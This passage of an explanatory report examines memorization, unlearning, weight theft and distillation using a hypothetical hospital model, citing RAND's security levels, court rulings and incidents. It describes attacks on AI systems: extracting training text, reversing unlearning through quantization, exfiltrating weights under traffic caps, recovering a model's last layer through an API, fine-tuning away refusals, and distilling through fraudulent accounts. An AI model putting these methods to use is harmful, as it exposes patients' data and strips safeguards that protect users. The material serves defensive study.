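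The filter itself can leak information. A customer who has half of a note could paste it in and ask the model to repeat it. If the answer stops abruptly, the note was probably in the training data. The group can reduce this risk by giving the same reply for every kind of blocked answer.

Refusals are easier to get around than filters, as the experiments with commercial products showed. Neither helps if somebody steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without them. Both are still worth having, since they stop accidental leaks and slow down a customer who is trying to cause one.

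### Retraining without the data

If the woman with chest pain asks the group to delete her data, the surest way to remove its influence is to fine-tune the original open-weight model again without her notes. The group doesn't have to repeat the pre-training, which keeps the cost down. European law normally gives an organisation one month to respond to such a request. At a hypothetical $30,000 per run, handling all new requests together once a month would cost $360,000 a year.

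Engineers who retrain a model to remove someone's notes must take the notes out of everything that feeds the new run, including reworded versions and any logged prompts that contain them. Then they must delete the old weights and their backups. They have no control over a model that someone else distilled from the old weights.

The group could reduce the retraining needed by dividing its patients into ten batches in advance and training a separate small set of added weights on each batch's notes. To meet a deletion request, it would then have to retrain only one of the ten sets. However, each set would learn from only a tenth of the notes, and the system would have to combine ten answers.

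### Approximate unlearning and how to test it

Approximate unlearning is meant to get the same result without retraining. A common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted notes, changing the weights to make those notes less probable, while training normally on other notes so that the model keeps its general ability. Ideally, nobody could tell the result from a model that had never been trained on the unwanted notes.

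An auditor can test unlearning by comparing the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model trained without the record (Ribero, *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, 2026). If the outputs differ by more than an agreed amount, the unlearning has failed. Large models vary so much from run to run that a reliable comparison can take a huge number of samples. Google's new test is meant to reduce that number. Nachez's *Machine unlearning* reports that in one audit of a differential privacy method, the test found violations with a few thousand samples where an older tool could need millions, but Google hadn't yet validated it on large language models. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), by Sarmasarkar and a co-author, tests a different auditor on small images and Shakespeare's text. This auditor can show that a claim of unlearning is false. Passing such a test is weaker evidence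 that the unlearning worked, because a different test might still find the record.

A group that trains a comparison model has already done the retraining it hoped to avoid. It makes more sense to do this once, on a trial set of notes, to test whether an unlearning method works. If it does, the group could use that method for later requests.

Many researchers test with membership inference instead, but Tu, Hu and Ma (2025) warn in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that the usual scores from such tests have several pitfalls. Too much unlearning can also leak information. If the model gives the woman's note a far lower probability than it gives similar notes it never saw, an attacker could infer that she had been a patient and had asked to be forgotten.

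### Whether removed material comes back

Supposedly removed material can return after ordinary changes to a model, such as quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. At 4 bits each, the hospital group's weights would take up 35 gigabytes instead of 140. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

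Compressing a model can undo unlearning, mostly because compression rounds the weights. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.405. If the compressed format can only store multiples of 0.05, both values become 0.40 and the change disappears. Unlearning methods designed to limit damage to the model make small changes, which rounding is most likely to erase.

Further training can also restore removed material. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, took models that had undergone unlearning and trained them on small amounts of loosely related text. After training on general information about the Harry Potter series, a model again produced passages from the books. The hospital group fine-tunes its model on new notes from the same wards every year, so it could accidentally restore a deleted passage.

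Unlearning may still be useful as a stopgap until the next full retraining. The group should test the exact version that customers will use, after any compression. It shouldn't rely on one test to tell a patient that her data is gone.

### Personal data in the weights

What a patient or an author can demand depends partly on whether the law regards a model as containing its training data. If so, a deletion request or a court order may apply to the model's weights. Otherwise, it can apply only to the training files and the model's answers.

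In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it is insignificant, and so is the chance that queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and decide case by case. The opinion guides regulators, but courts don't have to follow it.

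This makes the extraction tests legally important. If about 12,000 of the group's notes contain a passage that a customer could extract, the group would struggle to call its model anonymous. Test results, records of deduplication and a differential privacy guarantee would be useful evidence that a safer model is anonymous. According to the opinion, regulators may order a developer that has used personal data unlawfully to erase the data or, if that isn't enough and the order is proportionate, the model itself.

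A model's answers can be personal data even if its weights are not. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* points out that this includes false statements about an identifiable person. If the model invents a diagnosis for a real patient, the group may have a data protection problem even if it leaked nothing from the notes.

### Copyright rulings in Munich and London

Courts have disagreed in copyright cases about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. OpenAI accepted that it had trained on the lyrics but denied that its models contained copies. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, very simple requests, such as asking for the text of a named song,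 were enough to retrieve the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court concluded that the weights held the lyrics in a fixed form, which is what EU law requires for a copy. GEMA didn't have to show where in the weights the lyrics were.

The court also refused to apply the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for automated analysis. According to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), it granted most of what GEMA asked for, including an injunction, information and damages. The ruling isn't final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

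A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had trained partly on photographs from Getty Images. Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. It had also dropped its copyright claim about the generated images, saying that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. The judge rejected the remaining claim, that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), she found that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training and store no copy.

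| | GEMA v OpenAI, Munich | Getty v Stability AI, London |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
| What the claimant argued about the weights | They contain the lyrics | Making them would have infringed copyright in Britain |
| Evidence of memorization | Simple prompts returned the lyrics | Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs |
| Finding | Memorized lyrics in the weights are copies | The weights are not an infringing copy and do not store one |
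| What a deletion order could cover | Training files, outputs and weights | Training files and outputs, but not weights |

The rulings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* stresses that Getty never claimed that the model stored its photographs, so the judge didn't have to weigh evidence like GEMA's. A British claimant who could extract long passages from a language model might do better. On appeal, Getty instead argues that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no copy, according to Tobitt (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

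Under the Munich reasoning, an output filter wouldn't be enough, because the copy would still be in the weights. The developer would have to retrain the model, make it unlearn the lyrics or stop using it. Unlearning would be risky, because if the lyrics came back after quantization, the claimant could argue that they had been in the weights all along. German law also lets rightsholders demand the destruction of unlawful copies, although the court didn't order this when it ruled for GEMA. Under the London reasoning, a claimant may only be able to get the prompts blocked, and the developer can keep the weights.

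Technical experts also differ in how they describe the weights. Cooper and colleagues say that extractable text is copied inside the model, and note that US courts can order the destruction of infringing material, as they have with pirated DVDs. But memorization varies so much between books that a finding about one is little evidence about another. VaultGemma's developers use the word "memorize" while expressly denying that a model contains a copy of its training data. Both sides accept that a model can sometimes reproduce the text, but they disagree about whether that ability amounts to a copy, and measurements alone can't settle that question.

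The EU's Court of Justice may not soon settle whether the mining exception covers the training of language models. In a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He added that the exception generally does cover such training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. Under the exception's main conditions, the developer must have lawful access to the works, and their owners must not have opted out (Hannes Snellman, *AI And Copyright*, 2026).

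For the hospital's patients, data protection law matters more than any of these copyright cases. Copyright protects the wording of a note, which the patient didn't write, and it offers little help if the model reveals a diagnosis in new words. If the group's weights contain personal data, a thief who copies the weights file has also taken patients' data. The group would normally have to report the theft to its regulator within 72 hours of discovering it.

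## Protecting model weights from theft

Most of what a developer spends on training goes into producing a single file, the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Building an equally good model takes chips, data and methods, but a thief who has the weights needs only enough hardware to run them and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

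A developer can't keep this file locked away, because every machine that runs the model has to load it. The hospital group's servers use all 70 billion weights for each token they generate. Encrypting the stored file doesn't protect the readable copy in a server's memory, although confidential computing is designed to help protect that copy. If the group runs the model on four servers and keeps a stored copy and a backup, it has six copies to guard.

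An owner can disable a stolen password by replacing it, but stolen weights still work after the owner trains new ones. The stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but that doesn't protect any patients whose records can be extracted from them.

The hospital group fine-tuned a public model, so a thief gains only what fine-tuning taught the model about writing discharge letters and whatever it memorized from patients' notes. A rival would save the cost of collecting and labelling a million notes. The thief could also query the model without the group's filters, logs or request limits.

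### How long a theft takes

Network speeds are usually measured in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so the group's 140-gigabyte file is 1,120 gigabits. At 1 gigabit per second, a normal speed for a server, copying the file out takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. An on-call engineer might not have read the alert by then. If the group caps outgoing traffic at 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 14 days.

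A thief may not need the whole file, because a model often still works well with its weights rounded to 4 bits. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take this smaller version. To allow for other techniques, it suggests setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

Even that may be too generous for the hospital group. If its engineers fine-tuned a public model by training a small set of added weights, a thief can download the public model and needs to steal only the added weights. With 200 million added weights, an invented but plausible number, the stolen file would be 0.4 GB.

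| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights, 140 GB | 4-bit copy, 35 GB | Added weights only, 0.4 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second, no cap | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 10 GB a day | 14 days | 3.5 days | 1 hour |
| 100 MB a day | 3.8 years | 350 days | 4 days |
| 400 KB an hour | 40 years | 10 years | 42 days |

Changing all 70 billion weights would only partly protect the group. The thief could subtract the public weights from the stolen ones and send the differences, which are mostly small and may compress well. Compressed to one bit per weight, they would take up less than 9 GB, so the thief could send them in a single day under the 10 GB daily cap.

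The group could probably set a much lower cap. If its model writes 20,000 answers a day at 2 kilobytes each, only 40 MB of text needs to leave the server, so a limit of 100 MB a day would leave plenty of room. This works only if the server does nothing except run the model, so backups and software updates need a separate route with its own controls. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

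The last row of the table comes from RAND's example of a server where researchers can run any code they like on the weights but can take out only 400 KB an hour, or 3.5 GB a year. That is about 0.35% of a one-terabyte model, below the 1% a year that RAND gives as an example of a safe limit. It is 2.5% of the hospital group's full weights and nearly nine complete copies of the added weights. RAND acknowledges that the method may stop working if the theft of small models becomes dangerous.

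The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both views could be right for different systems. A server that only sends text has little legitimate traffic in which a thief could hide stolen weights, whereas a research cluster that moves large files all day has a lot.

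### How the thief gets in

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways in which an attacker could make progress towards stealing weights. It grouped them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a flaw that nobody has patched;
- stealing or guessing credentials;
- breaking the access control system;
- getting around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection;
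- attacking the AI software or the model itself, which includes distillation;
- eavesdropping on networks and equipment;
- entering buildings or handling devices;
- compromising suppliers;
- bribing, threatening or planting staff.

Most of the 38 attack methods have already worked against real organisations. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable, mentioned by RAND, that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND stresses that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, the hospital group could spend its whole budget on patching software and still lose the weights to an engineer who copies them onto a drive.

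The experts also estimated which attackers could use each method, and thought eight of the 38 were probably feasible only for governments and similarly capable organisations. RAND suspects that its list understates the threat because many state operations never become public.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and matches each class with a security level. A system at level 3, for example, should be able to stop most attackers in the third class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

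| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypt the weights; restrict and log access; require multi-factor authentication |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keep weights on servers only; track every copy; hire outsiders to test the defences |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly; require two people to approve sensitive code changes; screen staff |
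| 4 | 100 specialists with state resources, a year, up to $10 million | Limit output in hardware; use confidential computing; review attempts to take the weights out |
| 5 | 1,000 experts with state resources, several years, up to $1 billion | Cut stored weights off from all outside networks; supervise everyone who has access |

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. A layer counts only if it should hold even after all the others have failed, so two locks that open with the same stolen password count as one layer.

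The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most to the hospital group, because level 2 doesn't cover insiders. At level 3, staff can use the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND gives three options. The interface can offer a few approved functions, such as returning the model's answer to a text input. It can accept any code but limit the output. Or staff can work freely with the weights in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out electronic storage.

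The approved functions need careful design. If an interface returns one weight per call, a program can copy a model with 70 billion weights by calling it 70 billion times. Many popular tools for debugging models don't meet RAND's requirement because they give the user all the weights.

For researchers who need more freedom, RAND suggests a monthly allowance of 1 GB of output each, given to no more than 50 people. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 35 months to take a 4-bit copy of the hospital group's model, and five working together would need seven months. The 0.4 GB of added weights would fit within one researcher's allowance for the first month. A small organisation should therefore use the first option wherever it can, and check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume.

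RAND presents the levels as a way to compare defences and their likely results, not as a standard that guarantees those results. The levels rest mainly on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about levels 1 and 2 than about the others. A few thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously delay the most capable states. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet achieve level 5. It also expected new methods and tools to let more people carry out existing attacks, so the budgets in the table may already be too high.

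The hospital group should probably implement all of level 2 and the parts of level 3 that deal with insiders. Defending the weights against a determined government would cost far more and wouldn't achieve much while the notes were easier to take. The group should protect the notes at least as well as the weights, because they contain everything the model might have memorized and, at less than 3 GB, can be copied out in under half a minute at 1 gigabit per second.

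### What Anthropic has said about its own defences

Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its private model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers can run only approved programs. The company also began limiting outgoing traffic, which slows theft because the weights are so large. It called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to make them low enough that it would very probably detect a theft before the thief had finished.

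This roughly matches the aim of RAND's level 3, except that RAND includes insiders at that level, whereas Anthropic said it still had to improve its protection against the more sophisticated ones. The number of controls also doesn't show how well they would work together against a real attack.

Anthropic has since changed its earlier policy, under which it would pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it could otherwise fall behind. One of the measures affected is a RAND security level. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the new policy includes RAND's level 4 in its recommendations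 for the industry and says that companies should guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix.

The company's reasoning is understandable, since strong security is expensive and slows research. But a thief can steal from whichever developer has the weakest defences, so a recommendation protects nobody if every company waits for the others to adopt it. To assess how safe a developer's weights are, a customer can ask which attackers its current defences are built to stop and who outside the company has tested them.

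### Why know-how is harder to contain

A competitor may want a developer's methods more than its weights. In July 2026, RAND extended its framework to cover "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with the latest methods would need only an eighth as much computing power as one using two-year-old methods.

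Stolen weights are useful immediately but give the thief only one model, while stolen know-how can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

The team lists 44 ways of obtaining know-how, most of them carried over from the work on weights. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, getting a researcher to reveal information in conversation, and learning from former employees. None of these would let a thief copy 140 GB of weights, but a valuable idea may take only a few sentences to explain. Ideas also exist in code, documents, slides, messages and people's heads, so keeping them off laptops is nearly impossible, whereas a developer can keep weights off laptops altogether.

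The report's five levels of protection therefore depend mostly on dividing up knowledge:

| Level | How the developer divides its know-how |
|---|---|
| 1 | No formal division; basic security only |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| 3 | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people |
| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments, and computers enforce the boundaries |
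| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

Higher security levels place much heavier restrictions on staff. Level 4 limits international travel and social media use, and level 5 bans remote work and may involve living quarters on site. Dividing information into compartments also keeps AI researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress.

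This evidence is again judgement rather than measurement, drawn from a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They agreed that people were the main risk. Most specialists with an intelligence background considered physical measures such as soundproof rooms essential, but some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. The hospital group has less to protect. Its labelling instructions and rules for cleaning notes have some value, but the first two levels should be enough for them.

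### The Google engineer who copied files for a year

The best-documented recent theft from a leading AI developer was of technical know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded them to his own computer. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Prosecutors didn't accuse him of taking model weights.

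At trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages. At about 3 KB a page, these would take up only 6 MB as plain text. Under RAND's strict limit of 400 KB an hour, which could delay a theft of weights for decades, uploading them would have taken only 15 hours. Uploads to Google's own cloud service may also have attracted less attention on Google's network than uploads to an unfamiliar outside server.

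Ding showed other warning signs while still employed by Google. He discussed a senior job at one Chinese start-up and founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's identity card to make it look as though he was in the office when he was in China promoting his company. An automatic comparison of door records with the location of his logins might have exposed this, as might a report from the intern. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases that ended in a conviction for taking an employer's data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND recommends training staff to report such behaviour and making it easy to do so.

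A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge left the trade-secret convictions in place but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, though at sentencing he described it as systematic and brazen.

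On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day. Ding must also spend two years under supervision and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The US State Department later sanctioned his business network, and he is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

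RAND's level 3 relies partly on staff knowing that theft has severe consequences. The standard range for Ding's offence was zero to six months, and the judge exceeded it because he thought it was too low. A sentence of that length may deter an engineer with a comfortable career, but perhaps not one who expects to become the head of a company by using the stolen files. Ding's theft went on for a year despite being poorly organised, so a more careful theft might never be discovered.

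### Leaks through people who had access

In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, then one of the most capable language models, to researchers who applied for them. Within about two weeks, anyone could download a copy from the internet. RAND considers this a definite case of an irreversible leak of a leading model, and a January 2024 leak from the French developer Mistral arguably a second. The LLaMA leak matters mainly as history, because Meta published the weights of later models itself, but it shows that a developer has little control once it hands out complete copies, however carefully it chooses the recipients.

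If the hospital group lets customer hospitals run the model on their own servers, it will be in the same position as Meta. It could give each customer a slightly different version so that it could trace a leaked file to its source, but by then the file would already be public.

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without taking its weights. Anthropic had limited the model, which has strong hacking abilities, to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg News, reports that a small group in a private online forum began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the model's web address using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had obtained from the training-data company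 Mercor.

The Next Web reports that the group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. Anthropic said that it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and that it had no evidence at that point that its own systems were affected. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks.

The group had access to the model but not its weights, although some headlines called this a leak of the model. The model was still running on machines outside the group's control, so Anthropic or its supplier could close the accounts, inspect any logs and keep the filters on. With the weights, the group could have run the model indefinitely, removed its safeguards and passed it on. Until their access is cut off, unauthorised users can still do harm and collect the model's answers to train a model of their own.

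Ordinary precautions would have helped. Somebody can guess a secret address, so the server should have checked whether each account had permission to use this model. A contractor's account should have given access only to what the contractor's work required. The Mercor connection also shows that a breach that exposes no weights can still help attackers find them. After a supplier reports a breach, the hospital group should change any predictable addresses and account names as well as the passwords.

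### Publishing the weights on purpose

A developer can avoid the problem of weight theft by publishing its weights. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, so the developer saves the cost of defending them.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers also benefits, because it doesn't have to send patients' records to a supplier, where they could be stolen from the logs. For a clinic that mainly worries about its own patients' privacy, this may be the strongest reason to choose such a model. Outsiders can also examine the weights, and much of the research on memorization depended on that. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that open weights increase transparency and help people find and fix flaws, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more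 vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought it at least as likely that they make it harder.

The main objection to publishing model weights is that the developer permanently gives up control. Users can train a published model to stop refusing requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for models altered in this way. The developer can't see what people do with their downloaded copies or correct mistakes in them.

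For the hospital group, the objection is decisive as long as its model has memorized patients' notes. In the invented test results, 30,000 notes contain a passage that the model has detectably memorized, and a customer could extract text from about 12,000 of them. Someone with the weights could also extract text from some of the other 18,000. Extraction methods will probably improve, and people could try each new one on the same weights for as long as copies exist. The woman with chest pain could ask the group to delete her data, but the group couldn't remove it from those copies.

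The group could still offer hospitals a model to run themselves by training a separate version for publication, using invented notes or differential privacy applied per patient. That version would probably write worse letters. It would also need stricter testing than the model behind the API, because the group could not add a filter or withdraw the model after publication if somebody found a leak.

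## Detecting and limiting the copying of a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what the hospital group's model can do by training another model on its answers, even if the weights never leave the group's servers. Suppose this takes 50,000 discharge letters, the same number of labelled examples the group itself needed. At 2 kilobytes each, the letters take up 100 MB. A network cap of 100 MB a day would make stealing the full weights take years, but the letters could leave within a few days because sending letters is the server's normal job. At 600 tokens per letter and an invented price of $15 per million tokens, the competitor would pay the group $450 for them.

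### How one model learns from another

In distillation, the model being trained is the student and the one it imitates is the teacher. If the student's developer can see the teacher's probability for every possible next token, training adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible at each position:

L = − Σ P_T(v | c) × log P_S(v | c)

Here c is the prompt and everything written so far, v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Most products return only text. The developer then sees just the token y that the teacher chose, and the formula shrinks to

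L = − log P_S(y | c)

which is the usual objective for training a language model on any text.

Suppose that after the words "The patient was discharged on", the teacher gives aspirin a probability of 60%, clopidogrel 30% and warfarin 10%. One query gives the student all three figures if it returns full probabilities, but only one drug if it returns text alone. The two training objectives agree on average, because the teacher picks each drug in proportion to its probability, but the developer would need about 230 text answers to the same prompt to estimate the 30% with a standard error of three percentage points. An advantage of text for the copier is that the student can use a different vocabulary from the teacher's.

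Probabilities can also reveal part of the model. In 2024, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models through the public API for less than $20. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of perhaps a few thousand numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores can therefore vary independently in only a few thousand directions, and someone who collects enough of them can work out the length of the list and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs. The hospital group can avoid this attack by returning only text, and its customers probably won't mind.

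Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model concludes that a new drug caused a patient's rash, the answer gives a student model only a few tokens to learn from, while the reasoning gives it hundreds and shows how the other drugs were ruled out. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) is mostly about protecting these reasoning transcripts, which the company considers the most valuable data for distillation.

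The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and it learns little about subjects its developer never asked the teacher about. It receives the teacher's training data only when the teacher's answers contain it, so a copy of the hospital group's model could learn a patient's details from an answer that revealed them. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, because the student's developer has little reason to collect refusals, though it could add safeguards of its own.

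### Permitted queries, suspicious patterns

Ordinary access control checks whether an account is allowed to send requests, and accounts used for distillation usually are. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt much like those the company had seen in distillation campaigns. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete, transparent reasoning. A bank analyst could have written the same prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

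In this statement, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The token counts in the table assume 2,000 tokens per answer.

| Company | Exchanges | Output tokens (assumed) | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.3 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
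| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 26 billion | Coding by agents, tool use |

Sixteen million exchanges with 2,000-token answers would produce 32 billion output tokens. AI Tech Connect's *Why 50–90% of Your Inference Bill Is Avoidable* lists Anthropic's June 2026 prices per million output tokens as $50 for Claude Fable 5, $25 for Opus 4.8 and $15 for Sonnet 4.6. At those prices, the answers would cost $1.6 million, $800,000 or $480,000, respectively. Prompts would cost extra, while shared subscriptions and discount resellers would reduce the total. The highest figure is about 2% of the $78 million estimate for training GPT-4, though a distiller must also pay to pre-train its own model.

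Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and other technical clues. Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of one campaign fitted MiniMax's product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't verify much of the attribution. It also competes with the firms it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips.

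### The US government's accusations

The White House made the same accusation on 23 April in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his reference to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". He also said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

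On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They think the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

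Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are wrong.

The advisory also calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". That can't be true by volume, because Anthropic's 16 million exchanges, at the assumed length, would equal about 0.25% of the 13 trillion tokens that Google used to pre-train the small VaultGemma model. A modest amount of well-chosen data can still matter a great deal in fine-tuning. Measuring how much would require training the same model with and without the teacher's answers.

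### Replies from China, and the charge of double standards

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied on 9 September. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* includes a translation of the reply. The ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It said that American companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models extensively, and that the US was using its security agencies to protect private firms' monopoly. It threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

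Nobody in this dispute denies that distillation is common. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the American developers' industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial use. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini. The disagreement is about permission. An American firm that trains on the answers of a Chinese open-weight model can run that model on its own servers, so it doesn't need a false account. The ministry's statement called the regional restrictions in American user agreements unfair but didn't address the alleged false accounts.

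The charge of double standards is stronger over training data. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over the work they trained on, and that Anthropic has already agreed to pay $1.5 billion over copied books. A company that trained on other people's writing without asking is in a weak position to complain when someone trains on its model's answers. That doesn't make false accounts acceptable, and the hospital group would still lose the same customers.

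### Account checks and request limits

A provider can require identity documents, a working phone number and a valid payment card. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes businesses that defeat each check: account farms, suppliers of phone numbers, brokers of fake identities and resellers of unused quotas. A developer in a blocked country sends requests to a reseller's server, which passes them on through accounts that look legitimate. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones.

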